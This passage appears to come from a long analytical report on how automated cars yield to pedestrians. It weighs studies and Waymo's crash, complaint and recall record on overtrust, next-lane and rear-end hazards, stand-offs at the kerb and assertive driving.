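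### Overtrust after many polite encounters

Overtrust means relying more on a car to yield than its behaviour warrants. *The Effect of eHMI Malfunctions on Younger and Elderly Pedestrians' Trust* uses the word only for the pedestrian's attitude and calls the pedestrian's behaviour overreliance. Pedestrians overtrust a car when they count on it to yield but it can't stop, hasn't detected them, or was never going to yield to them. Someone who deliberately steps out in front of a car that can and will stop is taking advantage of it, but hasn't misjudged it.

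Polite encounters could plausibly cause this, because people see that cars stop but don't see when cars can't. A pedestrian may watch a car stop from 40 metres away twenty times without learning whether it could stop from 12 metres. At 50 km/h, even the hard-braking automated car in the earlier example needs 16 metres.

Jayaraman and colleagues report that people who trusted automated cars more crossed closer to them, crossed more often when the car had priority, and looked at them less while crossing. In the University of Michigan Robotics Institute's *How can pedestrians trust autonomous vehicles*, Jayaraman describes this as overtrust that might lead to injuries.

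The measurements fit other explanations. The researchers compared crossing behaviour with the average trust in each of the six conditions, so the comparison also reflects other differences between those conditions. Stepping out 8 metres from a car that has slowed to 14 km/h counts as closer than stepping out 15 metres from one at 56 km/h, but it is much safer. People also waited longer when trust was higher, which the researchers interpret as a sign that they felt less hurried. A simpler explanation is that trust was higher at the crosswalk with a signal, where people had to press a button and wait.

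The eye-tracking results are better evidence, because the researchers analysed each driving style separately. While crossing in front of normal and aggressive cars, people looked at the cars less when they trusted them more. These correlations were modest, and the correlation for defensive cars was not statistically significant. Participants looked at defensive cars 25 percent of the time and at aggressive cars 13 percent of the time, possibly because slower cars stayed in view longer.

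None of this shows that months of courteous driving turn trust into overtrust. *A Review of Virtual Reality Studies on Autonomous Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction* (Tran, Parker and Tomitsch, 2024) covers 31 virtual reality studies from 2010 to 2020, and in 5 of them the car slowed down every time. The review cites a warning from Deb and colleagues that participants in such a study may learn to expect a stop and walk straight out. The same concern would apply to a street full of cars that always yield. However, participants in 29 of the 31 studies dealt with only one car at a time, and people often take more risks in virtual reality because they can't be hurt. Overtrust after many polite encounters is therefore a reasonable prediction, but the size of the effect is unknown.

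Jayaraman and colleagues suggest that cars could estimate a pedestrian's trust from where she looks and how long she waits, then drive more aggressively if she seems too trusting. This would be a risky way to teach her to trust them less, particularly if she isn't looking because she is partially sighted rather than because she trusts the car. A car could instead be less courteous but just as cautious, by slowing down and then taking its turn when it has priority. She would learn that it does not always stop, and it could still brake if she stepped out.

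### Passengers see a different car

Jayaraman and colleagues note that most research on trust in automated cars concerns the people inside them. Passengers have the whole ride to decide whether they trust the car to finish the trip safely and in reasonable time. Pedestrians need to trust only that it will let them cross, but they have a few seconds to decide, often about a car they have never seen before.

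Passengers may be willing to accept some extra yielding. Martín Serrano and colleagues cite a survey in which most respondents wanted automated cars to drive more conservatively than they themselves drive. However, the respondents were not experiencing repeated needless stops when they answered, and they may be less tolerant of them during a real journey.

Firm braking makes it easier for a pedestrian to see that a car is giving way, but it jolts the passengers. Gentle braking is smoother, but a pedestrian who can't tell that the car is slowing may stay at the kerb until it stops, and the passengers then have to wait while she crosses.

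## Hazards that excessive yielding creates

A car that stops for a pedestrian at the kerb protects them only in its own lane. The driver behind must also stop, and the pedestrian has to work out whether the car stopped for them. Critics of very cautious cars say people get hurt in each of these situations, but the evidence is much better for some than for others.

### The driver in the next lane

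A pedestrian may walk past a car that has stopped for her and into the next lane, where another driver has kept going. If both lanes run in the same direction, the stopped car may hide the pedestrian and that driver from each other until late. *Safety envelope of pedestrians upon motor vehicle conflicts identified via active avoidance* staged this in mixed reality, with a vehicle that stopped at a zebra crossing and hid another coming up behind it.

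Where the first car stops determines how late the second driver sees her. In the table below, she walks at 1.31 metres a second and would enter the second car's path just as it arrived. That path begins 1 metre beyond the side of the stopped car. The second driver's eyes are 2 metres beyond that side and 2 metres behind their car's front bumper. The driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 8 m/s².

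| Speed in the next lane | Distance the driver needs to stop | Distance at first sight of her, if the first car stops 2 m short | The same, if it stops 10 m short |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 33 m | 14 m | 24 m |
| 30 km/h | 17 m | 9 m | 18 m |

If the first car stops 2 metres short of the pedestrian, the second driver cannot stop in time at either 30 or 50 km/h. If it stops 10 metres short, the second driver can just stop in time at 30 km/h, but not at 50.

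If the next lane carries oncoming traffic, she can see the other car clearly but may not pay enough attention to it. *Young and older adult pedestrians' behavior when crossing a street* (Dommes, Merlhiot and colleagues, 2021) tested this with 30 people aged 21 to 39 and 30 aged 68 to 81, who walked across a virtual two-way street with no crosswalk. Automated cars, which had stickers and a roof sensor, always stopped for them, while conventional cars never braked. Each person did 120 trials, with cars approaching at 30 or 50 km/h and gaps of one to five seconds.

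The project's final report, *Projet AUTOMA-PIED* (Dommes, Olivier and colleagues, 2020), reports that people crossed in about half the trials when there were conventional cars in both lanes, and their critical gap was about 3 seconds. When an automated car yielded in the near lane and a conventional car approached in the far lane, they crossed in about 68 percent of trials and their critical gap fell to about 2 seconds.

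That combination, with the conventional car travelling at 50 km/h, produced 53 of the experiment's 103 virtual collisions. In 52 of these, the person had accepted a gap of one or two seconds. About one in seven trials with gaps that short ended in a collision. Older participants were involved in 35 of the 53. At their average brisk walking speed of 1.29 metres a second, they needed about 2.2 seconds to cross the far lane, so a two-second gap was slightly too short. Nearly everyone in these collisions was already leaving the car's path when it reached them.

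When the cars in both lanes were automated, they were certain to stop, so no collision was possible. People crossed almost every time, but more warily than in the other conditions, including when one car was certain not to stop. They set off about 0.4 seconds later and walked more slowly. The delay was longest when the cars braked abruptly at short range.

Dommes and colleagues' experiment cannot show that automation caused the risky crossings, because the automated cars were also the only ones that yielded. People might step out just as readily if a human driver stopped in the near lane. The practice trials may also have contributed, because they included automated cars only in both lanes at once, which could have taught people to expect both lanes to stop. The collision counts are a poor guide to the risk on a real street. Many real drivers in the far lane would have braked, and Schneider,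 Maruhn and colleagues write in *Pedestrian Crossing Decisions in Virtual Environments* that it is uncertain how far people in simulators behave as they do elsewhere. The fall in the critical gap is harder to dismiss, because it was large and appeared in both age groups.

This hazard may be worst while automated and human-driven cars share the road. Suppose two human drivers, one in each lane, each yield to a pedestrian 40 percent of the time, regardless of what the other does. The near driver then yields while the far one keeps going in 24 percent of encounters. If an automated car that always yields replaces the near driver, the figure rises to 60 percent. If automated cars replace both, it falls to zero. Real drivers may influence each other, however. In Minnesota, drivers yielded 75 percent of the time when an oncoming driver yielded. If the automated car's stop raised yielding in the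 other lane to that rate, the 60 percent would fall to 25, but one driver's yielding may not have caused the other's in Minnesota.

An automated car can reduce the danger by checking the next lane before it yields. If it has priority and a vehicle in the next lane isn't slowing, it can slow to a safe speed and go first, which delays the pedestrian by a few seconds. If she has priority, it has to stop, but it can stop well back and avoid any display that invites her to cross. Lower speed limits would also help, as the table shows. Dommes and colleagues recommend smooth, progressive braking, which should reduce the hesitation they observed but would not make anyone look at the next lane.

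### The driver behind

A car that brakes for a pedestrian may also be hit from behind, depending largely on how hard it brakes. For example, a driver following at 50 km/h might need 1.5 seconds to react and then brake at 8 m/s². To avoid a collision, that driver needs a gap of about 3 metres if the car in front brakes at 2 m/s², 9 metres if it brakes at 4 m/s², and 21 metres if it brakes at 8 m/s². Following one second behind leaves a gap of 14 metres, which is enough in the first two cases, but in the third the driver would hit the stopped car at about 38 km/h. A driver who sees no reason for the car in front to stop may react more slowly and need a longer gap.

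Early crash reports seemed to confirm the worry. *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021) examined 168 crashes that companies testing automated cars in California reported between 2015 and 2019. Rear-end collisions made up 62 percent of them, and the automated car was stopped or slowing down in about half of all 168 crashes. Waymo reported 15 crashes per million miles and Cruise reported 67, compared with roughly 4.4 for American passenger cars generally.

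These rates are not comparable. Human operators sat in the test cars and could intervene. California also required companies to report crashes that caused any amount of damage, whereas human drivers often don't report minor ones. Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, read the reports filed with the federal regulator on 736 later crashes and judged that a reasonable person would have reported at most 22 percent of them to the police.

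The early reports also contain little about yielding to pedestrians. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) describes 14 real rear-end collisions and two simulated ones. The other vehicle hit the back of Waymo's in all but one of the 16. In eight of the real collisions, the Waymo car had stopped for a traffic signal or sign, or was slowing gradually for a signal or for traffic ahead, as any careful driver would. Most of these eight happened at relative speeds below 6 mph (about 10 km/h).

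The better comparison counts crashes per mile and separates crashes in which the car hit something from those in which it was hit. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), the IIHS study, does this for about 50 million miles that Waymo's cars drove without a human driver between 2021 and 2024. Its figures for human drivers cover the same urban areas and years and exclude motorways.

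| Two-vehicle rear-end crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran into the vehicle in front | 0.04 | 0.43 | 91% lower |
| Struck from behind | 0.26 | 0.43 | 40% lower |

Human drivers hit others from behind and are hit from behind at the same rate, because every rear-end crash between them has one vehicle in front and one behind. Waymo's cars were hit from behind 13 times and ran into another vehicle only twice. Being hit makes up such a large share of their rear-end crashes mainly because they so rarely hit the vehicle ahead. With only 13 cases, the true rate at which they are hit could plausibly be anywhere from 65 percent below the human rate to 3 percent above it.

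Kidd, one of the IIHS researchers, told the Arizona radio station KJZZ (2026) that being struck from behind is among the most common crashes for Waymo's cars, and that the cars don't necessarily behave as human drivers would expect. This is compatible with the table, because a type of crash can be common among a fleet's crashes and still be no more frequent per mile than it is for everyone else.

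Waymo's own study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues), similarly found no significant increase in any of 11 groups of crashes over 56.7 million miles. ScienceBlog's report on the study mentions a slight increase in Phoenix in Waymo cars being struck from behind. That could be a local effect of how the cars brake, or chance.

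*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) covers all companies that file federal reports, including those that don't publish their mileage. Among the more serious rear-end crashes of cars with no driver on board, the automated car hit the vehicle in front about once for every eight times it was hit from behind. Without mileage data, the study can compare the mix of crashes but not how often they happen. The ratio could therefore be lopsided because automated cars brake abruptly and get hit more often, or because they rarely hit the vehicle in front.

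Jang looked for signs of abrupt braking by checking how often the car in front was stationary when it was hit. Automated cars were stationary in 52 percent of these crashes and human-driven ones in 65 percent, which Jang takes as a sign that abrupt braking isn't distorting the ratio. The check is not very convincing, since a car that is braking hard is still moving. If anything, one would expect a lower stationary share if more of the automated cars were hit while braking.

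An automated car that is struck from behind can still be partly to blame. Teoh and colleagues judged which vehicle contributed most to each crash that might have been reported to the police. The automated car was the striking vehicle in about 6 percent of 53 front-to-rear crashes, but it was definitely or possibly the main contributor in 13 percent. So in at least about four crashes, it definitely or possibly contributed most without hitting the vehicle in front. Teoh and colleagues don't say whether needless braking was the reason.

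None of these figures shows how many rear-end crashes followed a stop for a pedestrian. Under the IIHS coding rules, a crash does not count as involving a pedestrian if a car yields to one and is then hit from behind. Waymo's cars also had a far larger share of their crashes on slow streets than human drivers did, and may have driven a larger share of their miles there. Still, the rates make it unlikely that Waymo's present braking has greatly increased rear-end collisions. They are less informative about a car that stops for everyone near its path, because it would stop more often.

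The usual reply, that cars should brake earlier and more smoothly, is strong here. A car travelling at 50 km/h can stop gently if it starts slowing 60 metres before a crossing. This gives even a driver following too closely time to respond, and the car is no less cautious. The reply is weaker for heavy vehicles in close convoys. Ye, Che and colleagues (2026), in *Wait or cross?*, expect frequent sudden braking for pedestrians to make automated truck platoons, in which every truck has to stop when the first one does, more dangerous. Their experiment studied when pedestrians choose to cross and did not test this expectation.

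### Stand-offs at the kerb

Another alleged hazard is a car that stops when the pedestrian expects it to go, then goes when she has decided to cross. Barry Brown, Mathias Broth and Erik Vinkhuyzen found an example in the 18 hours of film, from 70 YouTube videos, that they analysed for *The Halting Problem* (2023). In the University of Copenhagen's *Self-driving cars lack social intelligence in traffic* (2023), Brown calls this kind of trouble the main problem in the footage.

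In the video, a family of four stands by a residential street with no pedestrian crossing. As the car approaches and slows, the two adults wave it on. It stops beside them anyway and stays for 11 seconds. The family starts to cross, but the car moves off and they jump back onto the pavement. Someone in the back seat winds down the window and shouts an apology.

The 11-second stop was a nuisance, but the danger came from pulling away while people were stepping into the road. The car therefore failed at caution as well as courtesy. A less courteous car that drove on in response to the wave would have been safer, as would one that stayed stopped until the family had crossed.

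A timer like the one in Varga and colleagues' predictive controller, which gradually stops waiting for a pedestrian who stands still, could cause this sort of mistake. A family that spends ten seconds waving and conferring may step out just as the car stops waiting for them. The software would have to start yielding again the moment someone moved, and the car would have to pull away slowly enough to stop again.

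The videos are good evidence that such encounters happen, but not of how often. Enthusiasts filmed them and chose which to upload, and odd behaviour presumably makes a better video. The researchers studied particular episodes closely instead of counting them. The footage is also at least three years old, and the cars may have improved since.

Brown suggests better timing as a remedy. In Stockholm University's *Timing challenge for self-driving cars* (2026), he says that drivers show their intentions by varying their speed, and that computers struggle with this kind of interaction. If the car had kept rolling when the family waved it on, slowly enough to stop if they stepped out, they could have seen that it was going ahead.

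### Cars that block the road

A stopped car can also harm people who are not involved in the crossing. In *Driverless cars can cause chaos on roads*, first published in The Conversation, Brown (2024) writes that automated cars tend to stop in the middle of the road as soon as they meet what seems to be a problem, including in incidents with emergency vehicles nearby. The University of Copenhagen's article adds a case from San Francisco, where fog led several automated cars to stop and block traffic, although the city is often foggy.

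A car that stops for fog hasn't yielded to anyone, although complaints of this sort often appear in arguments about pedestrians. It more likely stopped because its planner treats stopping as the safe response to anything it can't interpret. In Axios' *What San Francisco readers really think about Waymo*, one resident described a Waymo car that wouldn't drive through a floating plastic bag and held up traffic for a whole cycle of the lights. Another reader objected that such stories mean little without a rate to compare with that of human drivers, and the same objection applies to the fog example.

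In both yielding and blocking, the software may give too little weight to the harm of standing still. If a planner sets D, the penalty for a needless stop, at 8 seconds regardless of what is behind the car, it will delay an ambulance as readily as an empty taxi. Delaying an ambulance can be fatal, so D should be far higher when one is behind the car, and the car has to recognise the ambulance to apply the higher figure.

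Raising D doesn't require the car to drive on past a pedestrian who might step out. When the car can't interpret fog or a plastic bag, it can often pull over to the kerb before stopping, which keeps its occupants just as safe and leaves the lane clear. On a narrow street with parked cars on both sides, there may be nowhere to pull over. The car then has to creep forward or reverse, or a person has to control it remotely.

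### People who block a car on purpose

Someone who stands in front of a car that always stops can hold it there, along with everyone inside. Millard-Ball's argument about crossing "with impunity" also applies to pedestrians who want to stop the car rather than cross the road.

Camara and colleagues report that people stepped in front of automated minibuses for fun. These incidents show that people will block a vehicle without wanting to cross, but not that anyone set out to trap or frighten the passengers. Doing that would be much more serious, even if it happened rarely. A passenger alone at night could feel threatened after a few seconds, and measuring the delay would miss most of the harm.

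Better braking and timing don't reduce this hazard, because the blocker knows the car will stop and wants it to. Making the car less courteous doesn't help either, because even a car that always took its turn when it had priority would have to stop for a person standing in its path, as any decent human driver would. The car could force its way past only by threatening to hit someone, and its software could not reliably tell an attacker from a confused or drunk person who needed help.

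A car could protect its passenger from someone blocking the way without driving at anybody. It could keep its doors locked, back away or turn when the road behind is clear, and connect the passenger to someone who can call the police. Its cameras would also record the blocker's face, which may deter people who would have blocked a human driver with no camera.

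## How robotaxis have behaved around pedestrians

The fullest public record of automated cars among pedestrians comes from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. Its cars had driven 271 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. Critics have accused them both of yielding too readily and of not yielding enough. Both complaints could be accurate, because the cars seem to have treated other drivers and pedestrians differently.

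### Deferential at junctions, less so at crosswalks

SlashGear's *Waymo's Self-Driving Taxis Seemingly Go Off The Rails In San Francisco* reports that Waymo's cars annoyed people early on by driving too cautiously. Katherine Bindley, who covers technology for The Wall Street Journal, told NPR that the cars used to be "deferential". In WUKY's *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025), she gives the example of two cars reaching a four-way stop together. Between two human drivers, the more assertive one usually goes first, but a Waymo car would always let the other driver go.

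Waymo's robotaxis often failed to stop for Geoffrey Fowler, a technology columnist in San Francisco, when he tried to cross his own street at a marked crosswalk. He described the problem in The Washington Post in December 2024. *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* (Ionescu, 2024) reports that he would step onto the painted stripes, look at the approaching car and wait to see whether it stopped. In one week he recorded more than a dozen cars that did not.

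Waymo's cars failed to stop for Fowler a dozen times, but that number is hard to judge without knowing how many cars did stop. Human drivers would often have failed to stop too. In Shaon and colleagues' Wisconsin counts, drivers yielded to 30 percent of people who stopped close to the traffic and watched it, roughly as Fowler did. At that rate, 12 of about 17 approaching drivers would have failed to stop for him. His test shows that Waymo's cars don't always stop for someone on a crosswalk, but it doesn't show that they were worse than the drivers around them.

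Waymo replied that its software looks for signs that a person intends to cross, including forward movement, as opposed to just standing around. Most of Lyu and colleagues' participants waited until a yielding car had almost stopped. A pedestrian who waits for evidence that the car will yield gives the software less evidence that she wants to cross, so the car goes first, whereas it stops for someone who strides out. Critics of unconditional yielding fear that it will teach people to walk out boldly, but yielding only to people in motion could have the same effect.

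Waymo also told Fowler that a car might not stop if the vehicles alongside weren't yielding, according to Slashdot's *Should Waymo Robotaxis Always Stop For Pedestrians In Crosswalks?* This is cautious, because drivers in the next lane could endanger a pedestrian who starts to cross, but it leaves the pedestrian waiting at the kerb until those drivers yield.

The cars that passed Fowler were discourteous, but whether they were also incautious depends on their speed and on exactly where he stood. In a video of the test, he takes one step from the kerb. If that put him 1 metre from a car's path, then by the braking figures used earlier, the car should have passed at 13 km/h or less in case he walked on. If there was a parking lane and the car's path was 2.5 metres away, the car could have passed at about 46 km/h and still either stopped in time or been gone before he reached its path. Fowler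 wrote that the cars would "zip right past", which suggests they were going faster than 13 km/h, but that is only his impression.

### "Confidently assertive"

In late 2025, about a year after Fowler's test, Bindley reported in The Wall Street Journal that Waymo had deliberately changed its cars' driving to be what it called "confidently assertive". A senior director of product management at Waymo told her that overly passive cars can disrupt traffic. Waymo also said that it still designed the cars to respect the rules of the road and had not set out to make them bend any.

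People in and around San Francisco noticed the difference. Bindley told NPR that Waymo cars were now more likely to go first when they reached a stop first, and that observers had seen cars change lanes without signalling. In San Bruno, police looking for drunk drivers pulled over a Waymo car that had made a prohibited U-turn, and a remote operator apologised through the car's speaker. SlashGear repeats a witness's comparison of a Waymo car to "an aggressive, New York taxi driver" after it changed lanes in a tunnel.

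A car that goes first because it arrived first is only taking its turn, although human drivers used to benefit when it hesitated. An illegal U-turn or a missing signal, however, breaks a rule, and Waymo says it never intended that. Such errors may be a side effect of the new driving style or unrelated to it.

Every example Bindley gave in the interview involved other vehicles. The effect on pedestrians depends on which settings Waymo changed. If it reduced the weight given to delaying other drivers, pedestrians might notice no difference. If it shortened the time a car waits for someone standing still, cars would more often drive on before a slow or hesitant pedestrian started to cross. If it somewhat increased the planner's penalty for needless stops, little might change, since a car following the simple threshold rule would still stop for nearly everyone at a kerb.

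Fowler's experience also makes it doubtful that the cars became pushier towards pedestrians and drivers at the same time. In 2024 they were already driving past him at a crosswalk but, as far as anyone has reported, still giving way to other drivers at four-way stops.

### Left turns in Washington

Overhead cameras have given researchers more exact data on a few automated cars. Elayan and Kontar (2025), in *Consensus-Aware AV Behavior*, analysed a federal dataset in which 12 cameras tracked everyone passing through four intersections with traffic signals in Washington, D.C. The dataset contains 28 identifiers for automated cars, of which 14 cover a trip through all four intersections and 14 cover part of that route. A car that went round more than once could have received several identifiers, so there may have been far fewer than 28 cars.

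The automated cars made only left turns, four in a row, which suggests a test loop around a block. Elayan and Kontar don't say who operated them or whether anyone sat at the wheel, so they may not have been robotaxis. Left turns are still a demanding test, because a car turning left on a green light often encounters people crossing the street it is entering.

How robotaxis compared with human drivers at the same intersections depended on the measure. "People" here includes cyclists and scooter riders as well as pedestrians.

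| | Automated cars | Human-driven cars |
|---|---|---|
| Time to collision with people | Longer | Shorter |
| Post-encroachment times under 5 seconds, per vehicle | More | Fewer |
| Braking near people | Earlier and smoother | Later, harder and more scattered |
| Cases of a pedestrian hesitating | 9 | 14 |
| Entering a crosswalk while someone was crossing | 15 cases | More often |
| Gap to the vehicle ahead after the turn | Longer | Shorter |

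The automated cars were more cautious than human drivers when measured by time to collision. They fell below 3 seconds more often, but for less time on each occasion. They look less cautious when measured by post-encroachment time, which Elayan and Kontar calculated only for pairs that came within 5 metres of each other.

Counting short post-encroachment times per vehicle probably exaggerates the difference between automated and human-driven cars. An automated car that completed the loop made four left turns, while most human drivers passing through may have made only one, so the automated car had more chances to pass close to someone. But individual post-encroachment times were also shorter for automated cars, and that comparison doesn't depend on the number of turns each car made.

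### How a car can brake earlier and pass closer

The two measures can give different results because time to collision describes the car's approach, while post-encroachment time depends on how soon the car reaches the pedestrian's path after the pedestrian has left it.

Suppose a pedestrian will be out of a car's path in 4 seconds, but the car is 25 metres away at 30 km/h and would reach her in 3. An automated car immediately brakes gently, at 2 m/s², to 15 km/h and passes the point where she crossed 1 second after she has left its path. A human driver carries on for a second, then brakes at 4 m/s² and stops 8 metres short. The driver waits until she is clear before pulling away, and reaches the same point nearly 3 seconds after she has left the car's path.

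| | Automated car | Human driver |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest time to collision | 2.8 s | 2.0 s |
| Post-encroachment time | 1.0 s | 2.8 s |
| Speed when passing behind her | 15 km/h | 20 km/h |

The automated car brakes earlier and half as hard, loses less time, and passes much closer behind the pedestrian. This isn't necessarily dangerous, because the car is about 4 metres away when she steps clear and could still stop in 3.3 metres if she turned back. But the margin is thin and depends on her keeping up her pace. Elayan and Kontar suspect that the cars in Washington relied on people behaving predictably, which pedestrians on a busy street don't always do.

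The same manoeuvre is also harder for the pedestrian to read. She can clearly see when the human driver has stopped, but the automated car keeps rolling towards her, and she has to trust that it has timed its arrival correctly.

This may explain some of the hesitations. Elayan and Kontar counted a hesitation whenever a pedestrian walking faster than 0.5 metres a second slowed briefly and then sped up again while a left-turning vehicle was within 15 metres. They found 23, nine of them with automated cars. In several of these nine, the pedestrian began to slow as the car entered the intersection and kept slowing even though the car made no sudden movement. Human drivers often slowed visibly near the stop line, and people then walked on with more confidence.

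Nine cases is a small number, and Elayan and Kontar don't report how many turns by human drivers the other 14 came from. They consider nine a lot for so few automated cars, which seems right. But a pedestrian can also slow down to look at a phone or let someone else pass, and an unfamiliar car may attract a second look however it drives.

In 15 cases, an automated car entered a crosswalk while someone was still moving on it. The cars made 56 left turns in 14 complete loops, and partial trips may have added up to 42 more. If each case was a separate turn, this happened on between one in seven and one in four left turns. Human drivers did it more often. The danger varies a great deal, since the person might be stepping onto the far pavement or about to enter the car's lane. Some places require drivers to wait until the crosswalk is empty, so even the harmless cases could be violations there.

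Elayan and Kontar then asked how often the automated cars managed to be safe, clear to pedestrians and good for traffic at once. They checked each video frame in which an automated car was interacting with a person:

- For safety, the time to collision had to exceed 3 seconds and the post-encroachment time 5 seconds.
- For interaction, the pedestrian had to keep a steady speed without hesitating.
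- For traffic flow, the car had to leave the intersection less than 4 seconds behind the vehicle ahead, and the driver behind could not amplify its changes of speed.

Only 1.63 percent of frames met the criteria in all three areas, while 27.65 percent met them in two and 70.71 percent in one or none.

The 1.63 percent figure is mostly a product of the thresholds. The car in the example above would fail the safety test for passing 1 second behind the pedestrian, and so would the human driver who stopped for her. A car that deliberately left a 5-second gap to the vehicle ahead would fail on flow. Elayan and Kontar give no matching figure for human drivers, who might have scored just as badly. More usefully, they found that the automated cars met the safety criteria most often and the traffic flow criteria least often. That fits the complaint that cautious cars hold up others, though the study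 covered too few cars to settle it.

### Pedestrian injuries

The evidence on injuries is much more favourable to robotaxis. Waymo compares its own crash record with that of human drivers in Phoenix, Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Austin and Atlanta. Over 271.3 million miles up to the end of June 2026, its cars were in 7 crashes that injured a pedestrian. Waymo estimates that average human drivers would have been in 93 over the same distance in the same areas. On that estimate, its crash rate was 93 percent lower, at one such crash every 39 million miles rather than one every 2.9 million.

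Seven crashes are few enough for chance to matter. The underlying average could plausibly be from 2.8 to 14.4 crashes over that distance, using the standard 95 percent interval for rare events. If the figure of 93 for human drivers were exact, the true reduction would be between 85 and 97 percent. That figure is not exact, but it would have to be badly wrong to change the conclusion.

Waymo derives the figure for human drivers from police crash reports and official mileage data. It leaves out motorways and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also adjusts for the estimated 32 percent of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without that adjustment, the figure for human drivers would be about 63 crashes and the reduction about 89 percent.

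These are Waymo's own figures, but outsiders can check them because federal rules require the company to report its crashes and it publishes a list of the reports behind its totals. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed the 78 serious crashes that Waymo reported between mid-August 2025 and mid-March 2026, and concluded that Waymo probably could not have prevented most of them. That period includes the months around Bindley's report, so the review is some evidence that assertive driving did not cause a wave of serious crashes. However, few of the 78 crashes may have involved pedestrians.

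Waymo's 93 percent reduction in crash rate is relative to all drivers, including drunk and distracted ones, so its advantage over sober, attentive drivers may be smaller. Waymo would like to compare itself with that group but says it can't, because nobody knows how many miles people drive while sober and attentive.

Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* describes a video released by Waymo in which a man runs out from behind a parked car and the robotaxi stops before hitting him. In one of their examples, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues let a car drive on the assumption that a child behind a parked vehicle won't run out. The video suggests that Waymo's cars can cope with some pedestrians who do run out, though a company naturally chooses its best clips.

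Injury figures measure how cautious robotaxis are, but they are very weak evidence of courtesy, because a low injury rate doesn't prove that the cars give way. The cars that drove past Fowler did not hurt him, because he waited. If many pedestrians learn to wait for robotaxis, the cars could yield less often without injuring more people, because pedestrians would be preventing some of the collisions themselves. Fowler wrote that his family had learned that the safest place around an automated car is inside it. People also hang back from human drivers, so this doesn't undermine the comparison between their injury rates and those of robotaxis.

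The figures also leave out some harm that a car could cause by yielding. Waymo counts a crash only if something touched its vehicle, to match police records of human crashes. If a robotaxi stopped for a pedestrian and a driver in the next lane then hit her, the crash would not appear in the comparison unless she or the other vehicle also struck the robotaxi.

In July 2026, a Waymo robotaxi in Miami Beach was moving slowly and yielding to a pedestrian who was walking along the kerb, according to Waymo's report to the federal regulator, reproduced in The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*. The robotaxi stopped when a car pulled out on the other side of the street. That car made a U-turn and hit a cyclist, whose bicycle slid into the front of the stationary robotaxi. The cyclist was seriously hurt. Nothing in the report suggests that the robotaxi's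 yielding caused the crash, although a stopped car can encourage other drivers to move into a gap.

A robotaxi can also be involved in a pedestrian's death without having failed to yield. In August 2026 a car hit a man in Dallas and threw him against a Waymo vehicle in the opposite lane, according to police cited in CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). Neither Dallas nor Miami Beach is in the five areas that Waymo's comparison covers. The company doesn't yet publish a separate comparison for deaths because, it says, its cars have not driven far enough for a meaningful one.

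### Complaints and close calls

Residents' complaints are less reassuring than the injury record. In 2026 CNN found hundreds of incidents involving Waymo vehicles in government records, police reports, lawsuits, complaints to cities and videos, including alleged failures to yield to pedestrians. In San Francisco, people reported close calls with pedestrians, schoolchildren, crossing guards and wheelchair users, according to SFist's summary of the investigation (2026). Waymo told CNN that the incidents were a tiny fraction of its millions of rides.

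Waymo's reply is fair for crashes, which it must report, but weak for failures to yield, because hardly anyone files a complaint when a car doesn't stop at a crosswalk. Fowler recorded more than a dozen such cases in a week by watching one street, so official files probably contain only a small share of them. CNN's hundreds of incidents also include flooded streets, construction zones and obstructed emergency services, so that figure doesn't show how many close calls involved pedestrians either.

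Who these complaints involve matters as much as how many there are. A wheelchair user may start across slowly, and a crossing guard may stand still in the road. Software that relies on forward movement to tell whether someone intends to cross could misjudge both. This is a guess about the cause, but such a fault would be serious because these people can't easily jump back.

### Investigations and recalls

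In 2026, US regulators took up three matters involving yielding or people on foot. The most serious began in January, when a Waymo robotaxi struck a child near a school. KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* reports that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, opened an investigation. The investigation was still open in June, according to The Next Web's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones*.

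The car's speed before the child came into view is at least as important a measure of its caution as how quickly it braked afterwards. A careful driver goes slower outside a school than the street would otherwise allow. Records of Waymo cars' approach speeds near schools could show whether they generally do this, which a single collision can't.

NHTSA is also investigating whether Waymo's robotaxis stop for school buses. American drivers have to stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm to let children on or off. Waymo's robotaxis drove past stopped buses in Atlanta and Austin, and the company recalled its software in December 2025. On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked, covering 2,895 vehicles, as Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) and The Machine Record's *NHTSA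 opened a recall query* report. Most of the reported incidents happened after 17 November 2025, the date by which Waymo said every car had the corrected software. Waymo mentioned no collisions in its recall filing.

The fix didn't stop the violations, and most of the incidents came after it. That doesn't mean the cars got worse, because nearly a year passed between the fix and the inquiry, and Waymo's fleet was driving more miles all the time. The absence of collisions is only mildly reassuring, because the stop arm is there to protect children whom drivers can't yet see. A car that passes the bus when its sensors show an empty road is relying on its own prediction where the rule is meant to replace prediction.

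Waymo's latest recall, in November 2026, covered all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. Waymo issued it partly because the cars had failed to stay stopped for the hand signals of police officers directing traffic on foot (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). The recall is a software update, so the cars stay in service (Hogan, *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*). An officer who has seen a car stop may turn away from it or wave pedestrians across in front of it. If the car then moves off, it endangers people who had good reason to think it would wait.

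### The effect of the assertive software

No public data show whether the more assertive software changed the risk to pedestrians or how often the cars yield to them. Waymo combines all its software versions in its injury figures. It says newer versions account for a growing share of the miles, and that splitting the data would make the results less certain.

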